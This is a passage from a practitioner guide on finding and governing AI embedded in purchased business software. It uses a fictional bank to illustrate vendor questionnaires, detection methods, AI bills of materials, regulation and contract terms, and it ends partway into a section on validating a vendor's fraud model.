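MAS led Project MindForge, in which 24 organisations, including banks, insurers and technology companies, wrote a handbook on managing AI risk. According to Fintech News Singapore, the handbook recommends that a firm start by asking each of its existing vendors whether their product "includes or is connected to AI components". It suggests asking particularly at renewal, when the buyer presumably has the most leverage. But if Aldmoor signed a five-year contract for its customer-service suite in 2023, renewal comes in 2028, two years after the summariser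 arrived. Aldmoor would do better to ask now, and to ask again at renewal.

The wording of the question affects the answer. MAS found considerable ambiguity about what counts as AI, even among banks using a widely accepted definition. Some banks instead identified AI by checking for uncertainty in a tool's outputs. A vendor's sales team may honestly answer "no" about a scoring formula that has been in the product for ten years. It is safer to ask whether any part of the product scores, ranks, predicts, recognises or writes anything, and whether it sends the buyer's data to another company to do so.

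If sending a form, chasing the reply and reading it takes two hours per product, Aldmoor's 300 products would take 600 hours, or about four months of one person's time. Vendors also have to answer the forms, and many receive similar ones from hundreds of customers. GovRAMP, which vets cloud suppliers for US state and local governments, suggests requesting documents that the vendor may already maintain, such as a model card, which briefly describes a model's purpose and limits.

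The main weakness of a vendor questionnaire is that the buyer can't check a "no" from the form alone. The person answering may not know what the vendor's own suppliers do, and a correct answer can become wrong with the next update.

### Release notes, terms and subcontractor lists

Vendors publish a lot about their products, but rarely in one place. Release notes describe new features. A data processing agreement, the contract governing how the vendor handles personal data, often comes with a list of subprocessors, the subcontractors that also handle that data. The buyer collects these documents, searches them for AI companies and for words such as "assistant", "smart" and "insights", and compares each new version with the last. If a language-model company appears on the suite's subprocessor list, that may be Aldmoor's only documentary clue to the summariser.

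Reading release notes for many products takes a long time. ServiceNow's *Combined AI Risk and Compliance release notes* (2026), which cover several successive releases of one product, have an estimated reading time of 17 minutes. At that rate, reading the notes for 300 products once would take 85 hours, although simpler products have shorter notes.

DataGrail, which sells privacy software, examined 2,400 popular business software providers to test how complete their legal documents are. It found that 63.6% of the providers that prominently advertise AI disclose no outside AI subcontractor in those documents, according to VentureBeat's *DataGrail report finds your vendor may be sending data to AI models* (2026). Its researchers compared each vendor's data processing agreement with its marketing, product documentation, public code and connections to other services. DataGrail's chief executive,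 Daniel Barber, gave the example of a recruiting tool whose agreement lists one company's language model while the tool also uses two others.

The 63.6% of vendors behind this figure are not necessarily hiding something, because a vendor that runs its own model has no AI subcontractor to disclose, and one that rents a model through a cloud company may already list that company for storage. Barber told VentureBeat he was "very confident" that the gaps reflected undisclosed AI rather than vendors' own technology. Lovett (2026) wrote more cautiously in the company's press release, *Privacy and AI Trends Report 2026*, that vendors "may not be disclosing" subcontractors. Some coverage dropped this caution. LaCasse, in *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts*, described the same vendors as "failing to disclose". DataGrail also profits from concern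 about the problem. Even so, a subcontractor list with no AI company on it should give a buyer little reassurance.

Some companies sell tools that gather this public information automatically. Transcend's *Vendor AI Usage*, a manual page for one such tool, says the tool lists "publicly announced, customer facing AI features" and lets users flag mistakes. UpGuard used website code and published subcontractor pages to study the 250 vendors its customers monitor most. Website code can reveal a chatbot on a vendor's home page, but that is weak evidence that the product customers log in to contains AI. These tools can save Aldmoor much of the 85 hours, but they cannot find a feature the vendor has never announced.

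### Administrator consoles

An administrator console is the settings area where the buyer's IT staff control a product for all its users. It shows the AI features that the vendor lets customers switch on and off, and it is the best place to learn which ones are already running. An administrator records every feature that writes, recommends or predicts, and notes whether it is on and for whom. Someone has to repeat this after each major update. At half an hour per product, checking Aldmoor's 300 products once would take 150 hours.

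Consoles vary in how much control they give over AI. GovRAMP describes a strong vendor as one that leaves AI off by default and lets administrators disable it, control it by use case and stay on an earlier version of the model. Many vendors presumably offer less. A product may have no switch for a model that works in the background, such as one that ranks search results or assigns complaints to desks, so Aldmoor can infer little from the absence of a switch about whether a product contains AI.

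Kovrr's *When the AI arrives inside software you already bought*, a blog post from a company that sells risk software, argues that turning off an AI feature changes what users see but often leaves the application's access to data unchanged. A later release can then restore the feature with the same access. An administrator who finds an AI feature should therefore record what data the whole product can reach, even if the feature is off.

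### Logs of network traffic

Many organisations route staff web traffic through a gateway that records which addresses each computer contacts. Security staff can export this log and match it against a catalogue of known AI services. For each match, they identify the computer, the program that made the connection, and the product that program belongs to. The method suits desktop programs and browser add-ons that call an AI service directly, and software that the organisation runs on its own servers.

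If the gateway already exists, matching takes little effort and software can do most of it. Tracing each match to a product takes longer. Canale and Soulis (2026) explain why in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of AI agents that employees install without permission. The log records a connection to an AI company but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same. Laptops often connect from outside the office network. A model that runs entirely on the laptop produces no outside traffic, and newer encryption can hide even the name of the service.

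The catalogue also limits what an organisation can find. Microsoft's product for this purpose lists more than 31,000 applications and cannot discover any that are missing from the list. Canale and Soulis's catalogue has 184 entries for language-model services. Besides the well-known companies, it includes resellers that offer many models through one address, and relays that pass requests on under an unrelated name.

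*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports experiments in which an observer infers from encrypted traffic which model is answering, what kind of prompt it received or what task a group of agents is doing. Canale and Soulis cite 97.7% balanced accuracy for identifying the model in one large benchmark. But the observer has to see the traffic between the caller and the model. For Aldmoor's summariser, that traffic runs between the vendor and the language-model company, where Aldmoor has no equipment.

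### Records of access to company data

Business applications often need permission to read data held elsewhere, such as email, files or customer records. An administrator can export the list of applications with such permissions, note what each one can read and who approved it, and look for those that come from AI companies or have access that seems too broad. The stolen Drift tokens carried such permissions. Exporting the list takes minutes, but working out what each permission allows and whether anyone still needs it can take days.

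The list shows what an AI feature could reach, but not whether one exists. As Kovrr points out, an embedded feature inherits the permissions of its host product. A file-sharing tool with access to every document in the bank needs no new permission when its vendor adds a summariser, so its entry doesn't change. Data that originates in the vendor's product, such as the complaints Aldmoor's handlers type straight into the suite, may not appear in these records at all.

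Tracing data can still reveal AI that other methods miss. In UK Finance's *Will you be caught out by PRA SS1/23?*, Simon Axon of the data company Teradata says that just listing all of a bank's models is "a huge challenge", and suggests tracing data to find the models that use it. Teradata sells help with this, but the reasoning is sound, because every model needs input and a bank generally knows where it keeps its payment records. The bank can trace data only as far as the vendor's server, and then has to ask the vendor whether a model uses it.

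### Scanning installed software

A buyer can also search its own computers, phones and servers for files that suggest a program contains AI. A scanner unpacks each program and looks for model files and for machine-learning libraries, the ready-made code that developers use to run models. The scan is quick, but someone who can read program files must then check the matches, because a file called "model" may hold an engineering drawing instead. The vendor's licence may also forbid taking the software apart. If the vendor supplied an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the AI in a product, the buyer could avoid much of this work.

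Scanning misses AI that runs on the vendor's servers, as well as some simple models on the buyer's own machines. For example, a formula that scores payments by multiplying a dozen inputs by fixed weights may have come from a statistical study, but in the program it is a few lines of arithmetic.

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a scanner that checks the files on a Windows computer for traces of 39 known AI tools. It also reads Windows' live record of which program holds which connection and compares the addresses with its catalogue. Unlike the gateway log, it can link a connection to a program. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless programs, repeating the test five times. It detected every agent in most runs. Two simpler rules, based only on how programs behaved, also flagged every "behavioural twin", a program that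 does the same things as an agent but connects to a service without AI.

A scan takes about 0.15 seconds, so hourly scans are practical, but they can miss brief activity. When an AI company shares its network addresses with other businesses, the detector can recognise a connection for only one to five minutes after the computer looks up the company's name. The detector caught an agent that worked intermittently in about one scan in three. Agents that staff install themselves differ from vendor features, but a desktop add-on that calls a model for two seconds whenever someone opens a letter would be hard to catch for the same reason.

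### What studies of phone apps found

Most of the measured evidence on finding AI in third-party software comes from phone apps, which researchers can download in bulk and take apart. In *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) examined the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of 33 categories of Google's app store, 16,500 in all. They searched the code for traces of 16 deep-learning frameworks, the libraries developers use to build and run neural networks. For example, apps built on Google's TensorFlow contained the text "TF_AllocateTensor". After checking the matches by hand, they counted 166 apps with deep learning in June 2018 and 211 in September. They looked only for models on the phone, so an app that sent photographs to a server for analysis counted as having none.

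In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) scanned 46,753 apps from Google's store and two Chinese ones, and found machine learning that ran on the device in 1,468, or 3.1%. In a test on 219 apps known to contain machine learning, their scanner missed 30, nearly 14%, because those apps used less common frameworks that were not in its dictionary. File names were an unreliable guide, because 24 of the 100 apps they checked followed no clear naming convention. Another 109 apps contained machine-learning libraries but no model, which suggests that they downloaded the model after installation.

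Sun and colleagues also tried to count apps that use AI on a server. These apps may not contain a library or model, so the researchers searched for the named components that Google, Amazon and Baidu give developers for calling their AI services. They found 1,341 apps with these components, almost as many as had models on the device, and 182 apps had both. The count leaves out apps that called only other companies' services.

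Newer scanners use a language model to interpret what they find. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) extracts the names of an app's software packages, functions, files and web addresses, and discards those already known to be irrelevant. It then uses GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to identify what each remaining item does and whether it is AI. LLMAID found AI in 1,366 of 3,819 apps published between 2019 and 2023, whereas an earlier scanner that relied on fixed rules found it in 603. The researchers checked 86 of the apps that only LLMAID had flagged and confirmed that 83 contained AI.

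In an earlier test on 382 apps, LLMAID took about 11 minutes per app. A faster version took under four minutes but found fewer AI components. Some developers disguise the names in their code to deter copying, which makes detection based on names less reliable. A current model would probably interpret unfamiliar names better than GPT-3.5, but it couldn't recover names the developer had removed.

The apps that LLMAID did not flag may be more informative. Liu and colleagues had chosen all 3,819 apps because their app store descriptions strongly suggested AI, yet LLMAID found none in 2,453 (64%). Some of those descriptions were no doubt marketing, and disguised names probably hid the AI in other apps. Many of the apps may have run their AI on a server.

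Language models make that arrangement more common, because most are too large to run well on a phone. In *LLMs in Mobile Apps*, Hau, Hassan and Zhou (2025) examined 149 open-source Android apps that use language models and found that 132 used them through an AI company's online service. They could read the source code, which buyers of commercial software normally cannot. Many of the apps were also small hobby projects, mostly chatbots, and not much like banking software.

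An app on a phone sometimes contains a clue that it uses AI running on a server. *Investigating Artificial Intelligence Digital Sovereignty in Mobile Shopping Apps* (2026) describes a forensic examination of three shopping apps in Nigeria. One of them, Konga, had stored a database called NCSmartech on the phone, with records of the user's searches and movements through the app. The name appears to refer to Netcore Smartech, an outside service that uses AI to personalise what shoppers see. The investigators found the supplier and the data collected for it, but had to infer the use of AI from the supplier's own description.

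### Estimating what remains hidden

If an organisation searches the same products for AI using two methods, it can use the overlap between the results to estimate roughly how much both have missed. Biologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They net some fish, mark them and put them back, then net a second batch and see how many have marks.

Suppose Aldmoor finds 60 AI components through questionnaires and 50 through traffic logs, with 30 appearing in both. The questionnaires therefore found 30 of the 50 components in the logs, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all the AI components in Aldmoor's software, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which here gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the two methods found 80 different components (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 remain undetected. With numbers this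 small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 84 to 115.

The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that a component found in the logs is no more likely than any other to appear in the questionnaires. This is doubtful, because some components are easier to find by either method. Both methods easily find a chat assistant from a well-known AI company, since the vendor is keen to mention it and the AI company's address is in every catalogue, but both can easily miss a small scoring model from an obscure supplier. The overlap then consists mostly of easy-to-find components, which makes both methods look more thorough than they are.

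The same three counts could come from a much larger total. Suppose Aldmoor really has 200 components, 40 of them easy to find and 160 hard:

| | Real number | Found by questionnaires | Found by traffic logs | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Hard to find | 160 | 24 | 20 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

Within each row the methods are independent, and the formula correctly gives 36 × 30 / 27 = 40 and 24 × 20 / 3 = 160. Applied to the totals, it gives 100, half the real number of 200, so Aldmoor would believe that 20 components were hidden when there were 120. The estimate is roughly N × pq / (pq + c), where N is the real number, p and q are the average chances that each method finds a component, and c is the covariance, which measures how far those chances rise and fall together. The estimate is too low when c is positive and too high when c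 is negative, which happens if each method tends to find what the other misses.

Aldmoor can reduce the error by dividing its products into groups, for example by whether the vendor advertises AI, and applying the formula to each group. But the overlap in each group will be smaller. With only three components in both results, as in the second row, one more or one fewer changes the estimate by dozens.

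Hau and colleagues' study allows a similar calculation with real data. One of their searches, mainly of project descriptions and discussions, found 132 apps that use language models. Another, of the code, found 46, including 29 that the first search had also found. The formula gives 132 × 46 / 29, or about 209 apps, so the researchers may have missed around 60. The real number is probably higher, because both searches used the same list of 33 keywords and would have missed any app built on a model outside that list.

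Two methods that look in the same place can produce a badly misleading estimate, because the formula cannot count what neither method could find. Liu and colleagues' comparison with the older scanner lists 546 apps flagged by both tools, 820 by LLMAID alone and nine by the older scanner alone. (These figures give the older scanner 555 apps, not the 603 reported elsewhere in the study.) The formula gives a total of about 1,389, only 14 more than the two tools found together. Both tools searched the same app packages, so the estimate leaves out any AI that left no trace there. For Aldmoor, such an estimate would leave out an old scoring model on a vendor's server that the vendor does not think of as AI.

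### Which products to search first

If a thorough search takes three days per product, one person would need about four years to cover all 300, and by then the early results would be long out of date. Aldmoor therefore has to choose which products to search thoroughly before it knows which ones contain AI.

The banks that MAS reviewed generally rated AI by its impact on the bank, its customers and others, by its complexity, and by how far the bank relied on it. Aldmoor can't use complexity to decide where to search first, because it can't judge the complexity of a model it hasn't found. But it already knows what its products are for, so it can list the decisions that matter most to customers and staff, such as holding a payment, refusing a loan, answering a complaint or rejecting a job applicant, and then ask which products supply information used in each one. Perhaps 25 of the 300 do, and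 a thorough search of those would take 75 days.

The customer-service suite would be among the 25, because it determines what a handler reads first. It might be left out if Aldmoor ranked products by price or by how technical they seem. For products in this group, the easiest steps should come first. Someone can sit with a handler for an hour, open the administrator console and read the subcontractor list. The questionnaire can then include specific questions about what they found. There is little point in scanning computers for a product that runs entirely in a browser.

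The financial industry broadly supports this kind of selection. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, told MAS that oversight should depend on "context, use, and impact", and warned against duplicating existing processes where AI is part of a service that is not specifically about AI. It also asked for the Singaporean guidelines to focus more on AI that firms buy directly from a supplier. The first request is sensible, but focusing on direct purchases could push Aldmoor's summariser down the list just because the bank never set out to buy it.

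Ranking products by the decisions they influence can leave harmful ones until last. A snack machine influences no decision that matters to a university, so Waterloo would have put its machines at the bottom of the list, although the harm came from what they recorded. Products that have cameras or microphones, or that handle medical or other sensitive data, need an early check whatever their purpose.

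For the other products, Aldmoor can send a short question now, repeat it at renewal and use a tool to monitor announcements. It could also pick ten of these products at random each year and search them thoroughly. If two of the ten contain AI that affects customers, dozens of the others probably do too, and Aldmoor's list of 25 was too short.

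## What should vendors disclose, and what should the inventory record?

Once Aldmoor has found the summariser, it needs a record that will still be useful in two years, when the complaints manager has left and the vendor has released twenty more updates. The 2011 guidance lists fields for such a record, but embedded AI needs several more, and the vendor holds most of the information needed to fill them in.

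### The inventory fields

In the 2011 guidance published by the FDIC (2024), regulators wanted banks to describe a model's purpose, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions on it. They also found it useful to list the inputs and their sources, the components (which may include other models), and the outputs. An entry gives the date of the last update and indicates whether the model is working properly. It also names the people responsible for the model and gives the dates of past and planned validations and the period for which the model should remain valid.

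An FDIC module for bank examiners, issued in October 2025, adds the bank's assigned risk level to the list of fields. If examiners find a model in use that is missing from the inventory, they are to assess management's reasons for leaving it out. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the earlier guidance, has no such list and calls only for "sufficient information to understand model risks". The old list is still a sensible way to provide that.

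These fields suit a model that the bank built or deliberately bought. The summariser has no contract or invoice of its own, so its entry has to name the host product, which is the only thing Aldmoor can renew or cancel. The entry should also name the fourth party that runs the language model, so that if that company has a breach or an outage, Aldmoor can search the inventory for every feature that depends on it. It should record the model's version too, because the suite's version number may stay the same when the model changes.

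Aldmoor also needs to record what data leaves the bank and whether it can switch the feature off, since switching it off may be the only quick remedy if the summaries go wrong. The entry should name both the feature's purpose and the decision it affects, because the two can differ a good deal.

Aldmoor's completed entry might look like this. Pellworth, the suite's vendor, and Corvane, the language-model company, are as fictional as the bank.

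| Field | Entry | How Aldmoor knows |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Puts a three-sentence summary above each long complaint | Release notes |
| Decision affected | How the handler treats the complaint, including whether the bereavement policy applies | An hour beside a handler |
| Owner | Head of complaints | Internal decision |
| Risk level | High | Internal decision |
| Restrictions | Handlers must read the full letter before closing a case | Internal decision |
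| Host product | Customer-service suite from Pellworth, bought in 2023 | Contract |
| Fourth party | Corvane, which runs the language model | Subprocessor list |
| Component model and version | Corvane Text 4.1 on 12 October 2026 | Vendor's email, unchecked |
| Inputs and outputs | Complaint text in, summary out | Vendor's email and screen |
| Data sent out | Full complaint, including names and health details; kept for 30 days | Vendor's email, unchecked |
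| Use of data for training | Unknown | Asked on 12 October, no answer |
| Can Aldmoor switch it off? | Yes, but only for all desks at once | Administrator console |
| Last update | Feature added in April 2026; date of last model change unknown | Release notes |
| Working properly? | Not known; at least one summary omitted a bereavement | Complaint file |
| Validation | None so far; planned for January 2027 | Internal plan |
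| Valid until | Not set before validation | Internal plan |

The right-hand column is not in the bank guidance, but it separates vendors' claims from facts that Aldmoor has checked. The entries marked "unknown" are deliberate. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for a US security think tank, recommend that suppliers explicitly record "known unknowns", and the same habit helps buyers. If a cell says "no answer" instead of being left blank, the next person knows that someone asked and can raise the question at renewal.

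Each feature needs its own entry, even when several share a host product. If Pellworth adds an urgency score to the suite, a validator will have to test it separately from the summariser, and Aldmoor may want to switch off one and keep the other. A spelling corrector in the same suite perhaps needs only one line, listing its host, its owner and a note that it affects no decision about customers.

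### The AI bill of materials

Aldmoor pieced its entry together from emails, screens and legal documents. A vendor could supply many of these facts in an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and AI services inside a product. It is modelled on the software bill of materials, which lists the pieces of code in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used piece of code, organisations can search these lists to see which of their products contain that code.

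SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, is one of two main formats. It lists each model, dataset or program as a separate item and records how the items are related, for example which dataset a developer used to train a model. Its fields are grouped into profiles, and version 3.0 added one for AI and one for datasets in April 2024. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, describe how a working group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. Only five AI fields and six dataset fields are compulsory, because the group prioritized adoption over completeness. A vendor can therefore produce a valid SPDX list that omits much of what a buyer wants to know.

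The other format is CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made version 1.7 a formal standard. A CycloneDX list has an entry for each component, and a model's entry can contain a model card with its task, training data and limitations. If Pellworth supplied a list for the suite, the part about the summariser might read:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
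  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "corvane-text",
      "version": "4.1",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Corvane" },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "summarization",
          "datasets": [ { "ref": "training-data" } ]
        },
        "considerations": {
          "technicalLimitations": [
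            "May omit details from texts longer than one page."
          ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "training-data",
      "name": "Corvane training data (contents not disclosed)"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first component is the model, with its maker and version. Its "datasets" line points to the second component, from which Aldmoor learns that training data exists and that Corvane will not describe it. The limitation is the most useful line for Aldmoor, because the customer mentioned her husband's death halfway down the second page.

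A model's maker and its supplier may be different companies. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* gives the example of Qwen-7B, a language model made by Alibaba Cloud and supplied through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The guide identifies the model's version by a long code that refers to one exact state of the files. A buyer that receives the files can check them against a code like this. Aldmoor never receives Corvane's model, so it has to take the version number on trust.

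### Government guidance on what to list

Government guidance on these lists is recent and voluntary. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies set out the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025). In May 2026 they followed it with 50 "minimum elements" in seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). A vendor would supply these on top of an ordinary software bill of materials. That July, the US cybersecurity agency and its partners updated the elements for ordinary lists in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026).

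Friedman and Leiserson doubt that the G7 list can serve as a minimum. Its elements are explicitly optional, and some, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two vendors could give answers a buyer couldn't compare. They propose a shorter list built around names, versions, licences, suppliers and origins, which vendors could provide now.

Friedman and Leiserson's shorter list would probably get more vendors to take part, but it leaves out some of what Aldmoor most needs. It concentrates on what the system contains, so it would identify Corvane's model without necessarily revealing that complaints about bereavement and debt go to Corvane. The G7 elements include the flow of data to outside services and whether the producer uses customers' data to improve the model. For a buyer of embedded AI, those two are worth asking for even if the vendor ignores the other 48.

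### How complete and accurate are these lists?

In the largest study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) found large gaps. They ran an automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, and scored each resulting list out of 100 for the information it contained. The average was 54, and no list scored above 69. Even these scores overstate how complete the lists are, because 20 of the points are for four basic fields, such as the name of the format, that the generator always filled in.

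The lists most often lacked the fields that a buyer would use to judge a model. Datasets appeared in 39% of the lists, technical limitations in 17% and a safety assessment in 10%. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A buyer that only checks whether fields are filled in would therefore badly overestimate how much information it has received.

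The generator may have caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 lists included an intended use, although model publishers often state one, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. But these models and their documentation were public. A generator has much less information to draw on when a commercial model runs on its maker's servers, as the summariser's does.

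There is less evidence on accuracy. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that records how developers train a model and then uses a small language model to write the list. Its makers tried it on eight open-source projects and graded the 124 fields it produced. They rated 59% as free of errors and 32% as good with minor omissions. The remaining fields, about 11, had substantial gaps or false statements. The tool had access to each project's code and training records, which a buyer does not have, so only the vendor could produce a list this way.

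Even with a complete and accurate list of components, Aldmoor would not know whether the summaries are any good. Two products with the same model can perform very differently because their vendors give it different instructions or data. The G7's performance indicators cover security, uptime and speed, but not accuracy. CycloneDX does have room for accuracy figures, and a sample in its *AI Models and Model Cards* gives an invented speech model a word error rate of 3.2% on general English. But such a figure comes from the producer's own test on its own data, and Aldmoor would still have to find out how often the summariser leaves out a death.

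### Which disclosures does the law require?

The US federal government has the same problem as Aldmoor on a much larger scale. The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, sets rules for how agencies buy AI and has applied to new solicitations since October 2025. Under the memo, agencies should write contracts that require vendors to give notice before adding AI features, and should consider asking bidders to disclose AI that the agency did not expect.

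However, the memo does not cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor or a map navigation system. In deciding whether a product is excluded, an agency considers whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. These criteria are close to a definition of embedded AI. The exclusion saves agencies from running a special procurement process for every office program, but also removes the memo's protections where buyers are least likely to look for AI. An agency that bought Aldmoor's suite off the shelf could reasonably treat it as excluded.

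Federal agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which listed more than 1,700 uses in 2024. A companion memo, M-25-21, continued the practice in 2025. The requirement applies to agencies and gives them no new right to information from vendors. The 2022 law that requires the inventories has the same exclusion for common commercial products in its definition of an AI system. Other buyers can still search the inventories for products they own. An entry is good evidence that a product contains AI, though a missing entry is not evidence that it doesn't.

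The EU's AI Act places duties on both the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A high-risk system must come with instructions that state its purpose, accuracy, known limitations and any changes planned in advance. The provider must also have a written agreement with each component supplier that specifies what information and technical access the supplier will give it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. The Act originally applied these duties to uses such as credit scoring from August 2026. A buyer can rely on the provisional postponement to December 2027 only if the EU has formally adopted it.

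These duties would not help Aldmoor much with either product if the bank used them in the EU. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include summarising complaints, and it expressly exempts fraud detection from the entry on creditworthiness. A separate duty has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with a longer transition for models already on the market. It requires these makers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. Corvane would therefore have to give Pellworth this information, but the duty does not require Pellworth to pass it on to Aldmoor.

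A US rule for health software, known as HTI-1, comes closest to what Aldmoor would want. Since January 2025, developers of certified electronic health records have had to give users 31 specified facts about any predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, its inputs, how the developer tested it for validity and fairness, and the schedule for updates. The rule suits embedded AI well because the company that sells the host product must disclose these facts, even if another company made the tool. It also requires information about performance. The developer may list some facts, such as the results of outside testing, as unavailable, but a hospital can at least see that they are missing.

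In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing this duty, as part of a wider cut in its requirements for certified health software. The duty remains until a final rule removing it takes effect. Hospitals that rely on these facts would be wise to write the same list into their contracts, where a change in regulation would not remove it.

### Contract terms

Most buyers have no legal right to the facts in Aldmoor's table, so they have to negotiate for them. Four contract terms cover most of what buyers need, and a vendor may more readily accept a weaker version of each.

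| Term | What to ask for | What to accept if the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 days' written notice before the vendor adds AI or changes the model behind a feature | Notice on the day, with a dated record of model versions |
| Right to refuse | New AI stays off until the buyer turns it on, with no loss of other functions | A right to leave without penalty and recover unused fees |
| Access for testing | A test account for the current and the incoming model, with permission to run the buyer's own cases | The vendor runs the buyer's cases and returns the outputs |
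| Fourth parties | The name of every company that runs a model or receives the buyer's data | Confidential disclosure to the buyer's risk staff |

Like the questionnaire, the notice term should cover any function that scores, ranks, predicts, recognises or writes, because the word "AI" leaves the vendor to judge what counts. The phrase "material change" also leaves the judgement to the vendor, so Aldmoor could instead name the events that require notice, such as a new model version, new instructions to the model, or a different company running it. The contract should also require the vendor to notify the person who keeps the inventory, not just whoever manages subscriptions.

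If Corvane gives its customers 30 days' notice before it retires a model, Pellworth can't honestly promise Aldmoor 60. Aldmoor should therefore ask how much notice Corvane gives, and whether Pellworth uses a fixed version of the model or always takes the newest. A fixed version gives Pellworth and Aldmoor time to test its replacement.

*Advanced Technology Operationalisation Framework for Financial Institutions & Vendors* (Savinykh and Bucicoiu, 2025) advises buyers to settle these matters while choosing a product, because intellectual property claims or unclear terms can block access to information later. It recommends that contracts state which documents come with the licence, which cost extra, and how much help the vendor's engineers and governance staff must give. It also recommends that vendors disclose every technology in a deployment, including auxiliary tools. For instance, a bank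 may object to putting its data into a language model even if the vendor uses the model only to check the quality of incoming data.

A small buyer may get none of this, but it could still ask for something close to Friedman and Leiserson's minimum, which is that the vendor knows what is in its own product and can answer questions about it. A single clause could require Pellworth to keep a current list of the models and outside services in the suite and reply to questions within ten working days. The payment card industry's security standard similarly requires companies to keep an inventory of the third-party components in their custom software. Aldmoor would not get the list under this clause and would depend on honest answers, but a false answer would breach the contract.

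### What vendors object to, and how buyers can reply

Vendors often refuse disclosure, saying it would expose trade secrets. This objection is strongest for training data. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest model makers keep its contents and origins secret, so this information will often be missing for the models that most companies use. A vendor like Pellworth may not have it either, because its own supplier withholds it.

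But little in Aldmoor's table depends on secrets of that kind. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that the suite has an off switch or keeps complaints for 30 days, and the supplier's name is not a secret if it appears on a public subprocessor list. When a vendor does have a real secret, it can often answer the buyer's question without revealing it. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that a buyer worried about privacy could ask for a formal statement or an outside assessment that the training data meets certain requirements, rather than for details of the data. That seems a fair compromise for most facts, although a buyer should prefer the outside assessment when the vendor has a lot to lose from an honest answer.

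Vendors can reasonably object that disclosure takes too much work. Suppose Pellworth has 400 customers, and each sends a different form that takes two hours to complete. The forms would take 800 hours, nearly half a year's work for one person, and most of the answers would be the same. Savinykh and Bucicoiu propose a common template, which would remove much of this repetition. They argue that vendors would also win more business, since a bank may reject a supplier that cannot document its models. Both work in the industry they hope to persuade, and a vendor with few serious competitors has less reason to believe them. Still, Pellworth needs to know which model it uses to run its own product, so telling its customers should add only modest work.

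The hardest objection to answer is that the vendor runs one product for all its customers. Pellworth updates the suite for everyone at once, and keeping an old version running for each bank that dislikes the new one would be expensive. That is a reasonable argument against letting every customer veto every change. But the vendor can still give notice by sending everyone the same message, and it can offer a switch because hosted products routinely have settings that differ between customers.

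Refusing a new version of a model already in use is harder. Pellworth could let customers stay on the old version for a few months while they test the new one, but it cannot offer the old version once Corvane retires it. Aldmoor would then have to accept the new model, switch the summariser off or leave the suite. It can realistically refuse the new model only if its handlers can still get through the day's complaints without the summaries.

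## How can a buyer validate a model it cannot open?

The vendor of Aldmoor's fraud tool will not show the bank its code. But Aldmoor can submit payments and read the resulting scores, and within a few months it usually learns which payments were fraudulent. A buyer can do a good deal of testing with only those inputs, scores and outcomes. US bank guidance recommended most of these tests in 2011, and they would work equally well for a hospital or a retailer.

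The right mix of tests depends on the product. RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates models for banks, checks anti-money-laundering software by recalculating results by hand for a sample of customers. For software that simulates a bank's whole balance sheet, it varies the inputs and tries extreme ones. It notes that testers often need permission to use the product's interface.

### Pinning down the vendor's claim

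The vendor says that its tool catches 80% of frauds, but Aldmoor first has to find out what the vendor counted. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card ten times and the tool holds only the eighth payment. The catch rate for this case is 100% if the vendor counts cards but 10% if it counts payments. The vendor may also have measured the 80% with a score threshold of 850, whereas Aldmoor holds only payments that score above 900.

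A catch rate also means little without the number of legitimate payments the tool holds, since a tool that held every payment would catch every fraud. If Aldmoor's tool held 1,000 payments last year and 70 of them were fraudulent, staff checked about 14 payments for each fraud they stopped.

Aldmoor should write down its definitions and its pass mark before it looks at any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the definition that gives the convenient answer. Here, a fraud is a single card payment that the customer did not make, and the tool catches it if the score is above 900 when the payment is made.

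### Sensitivity analysis

The tester starts with one realistic payment, notes how the score ought to move, and then changes one input at a time. For a farmer buying machinery, the (invented) results might be:

| Payment to a machinery dealer | Score |
|---|---|
| £10,000 | 610 |
| £20,000 | 690 |
| £30,000 | 760 |
| £31,000 | 930 |
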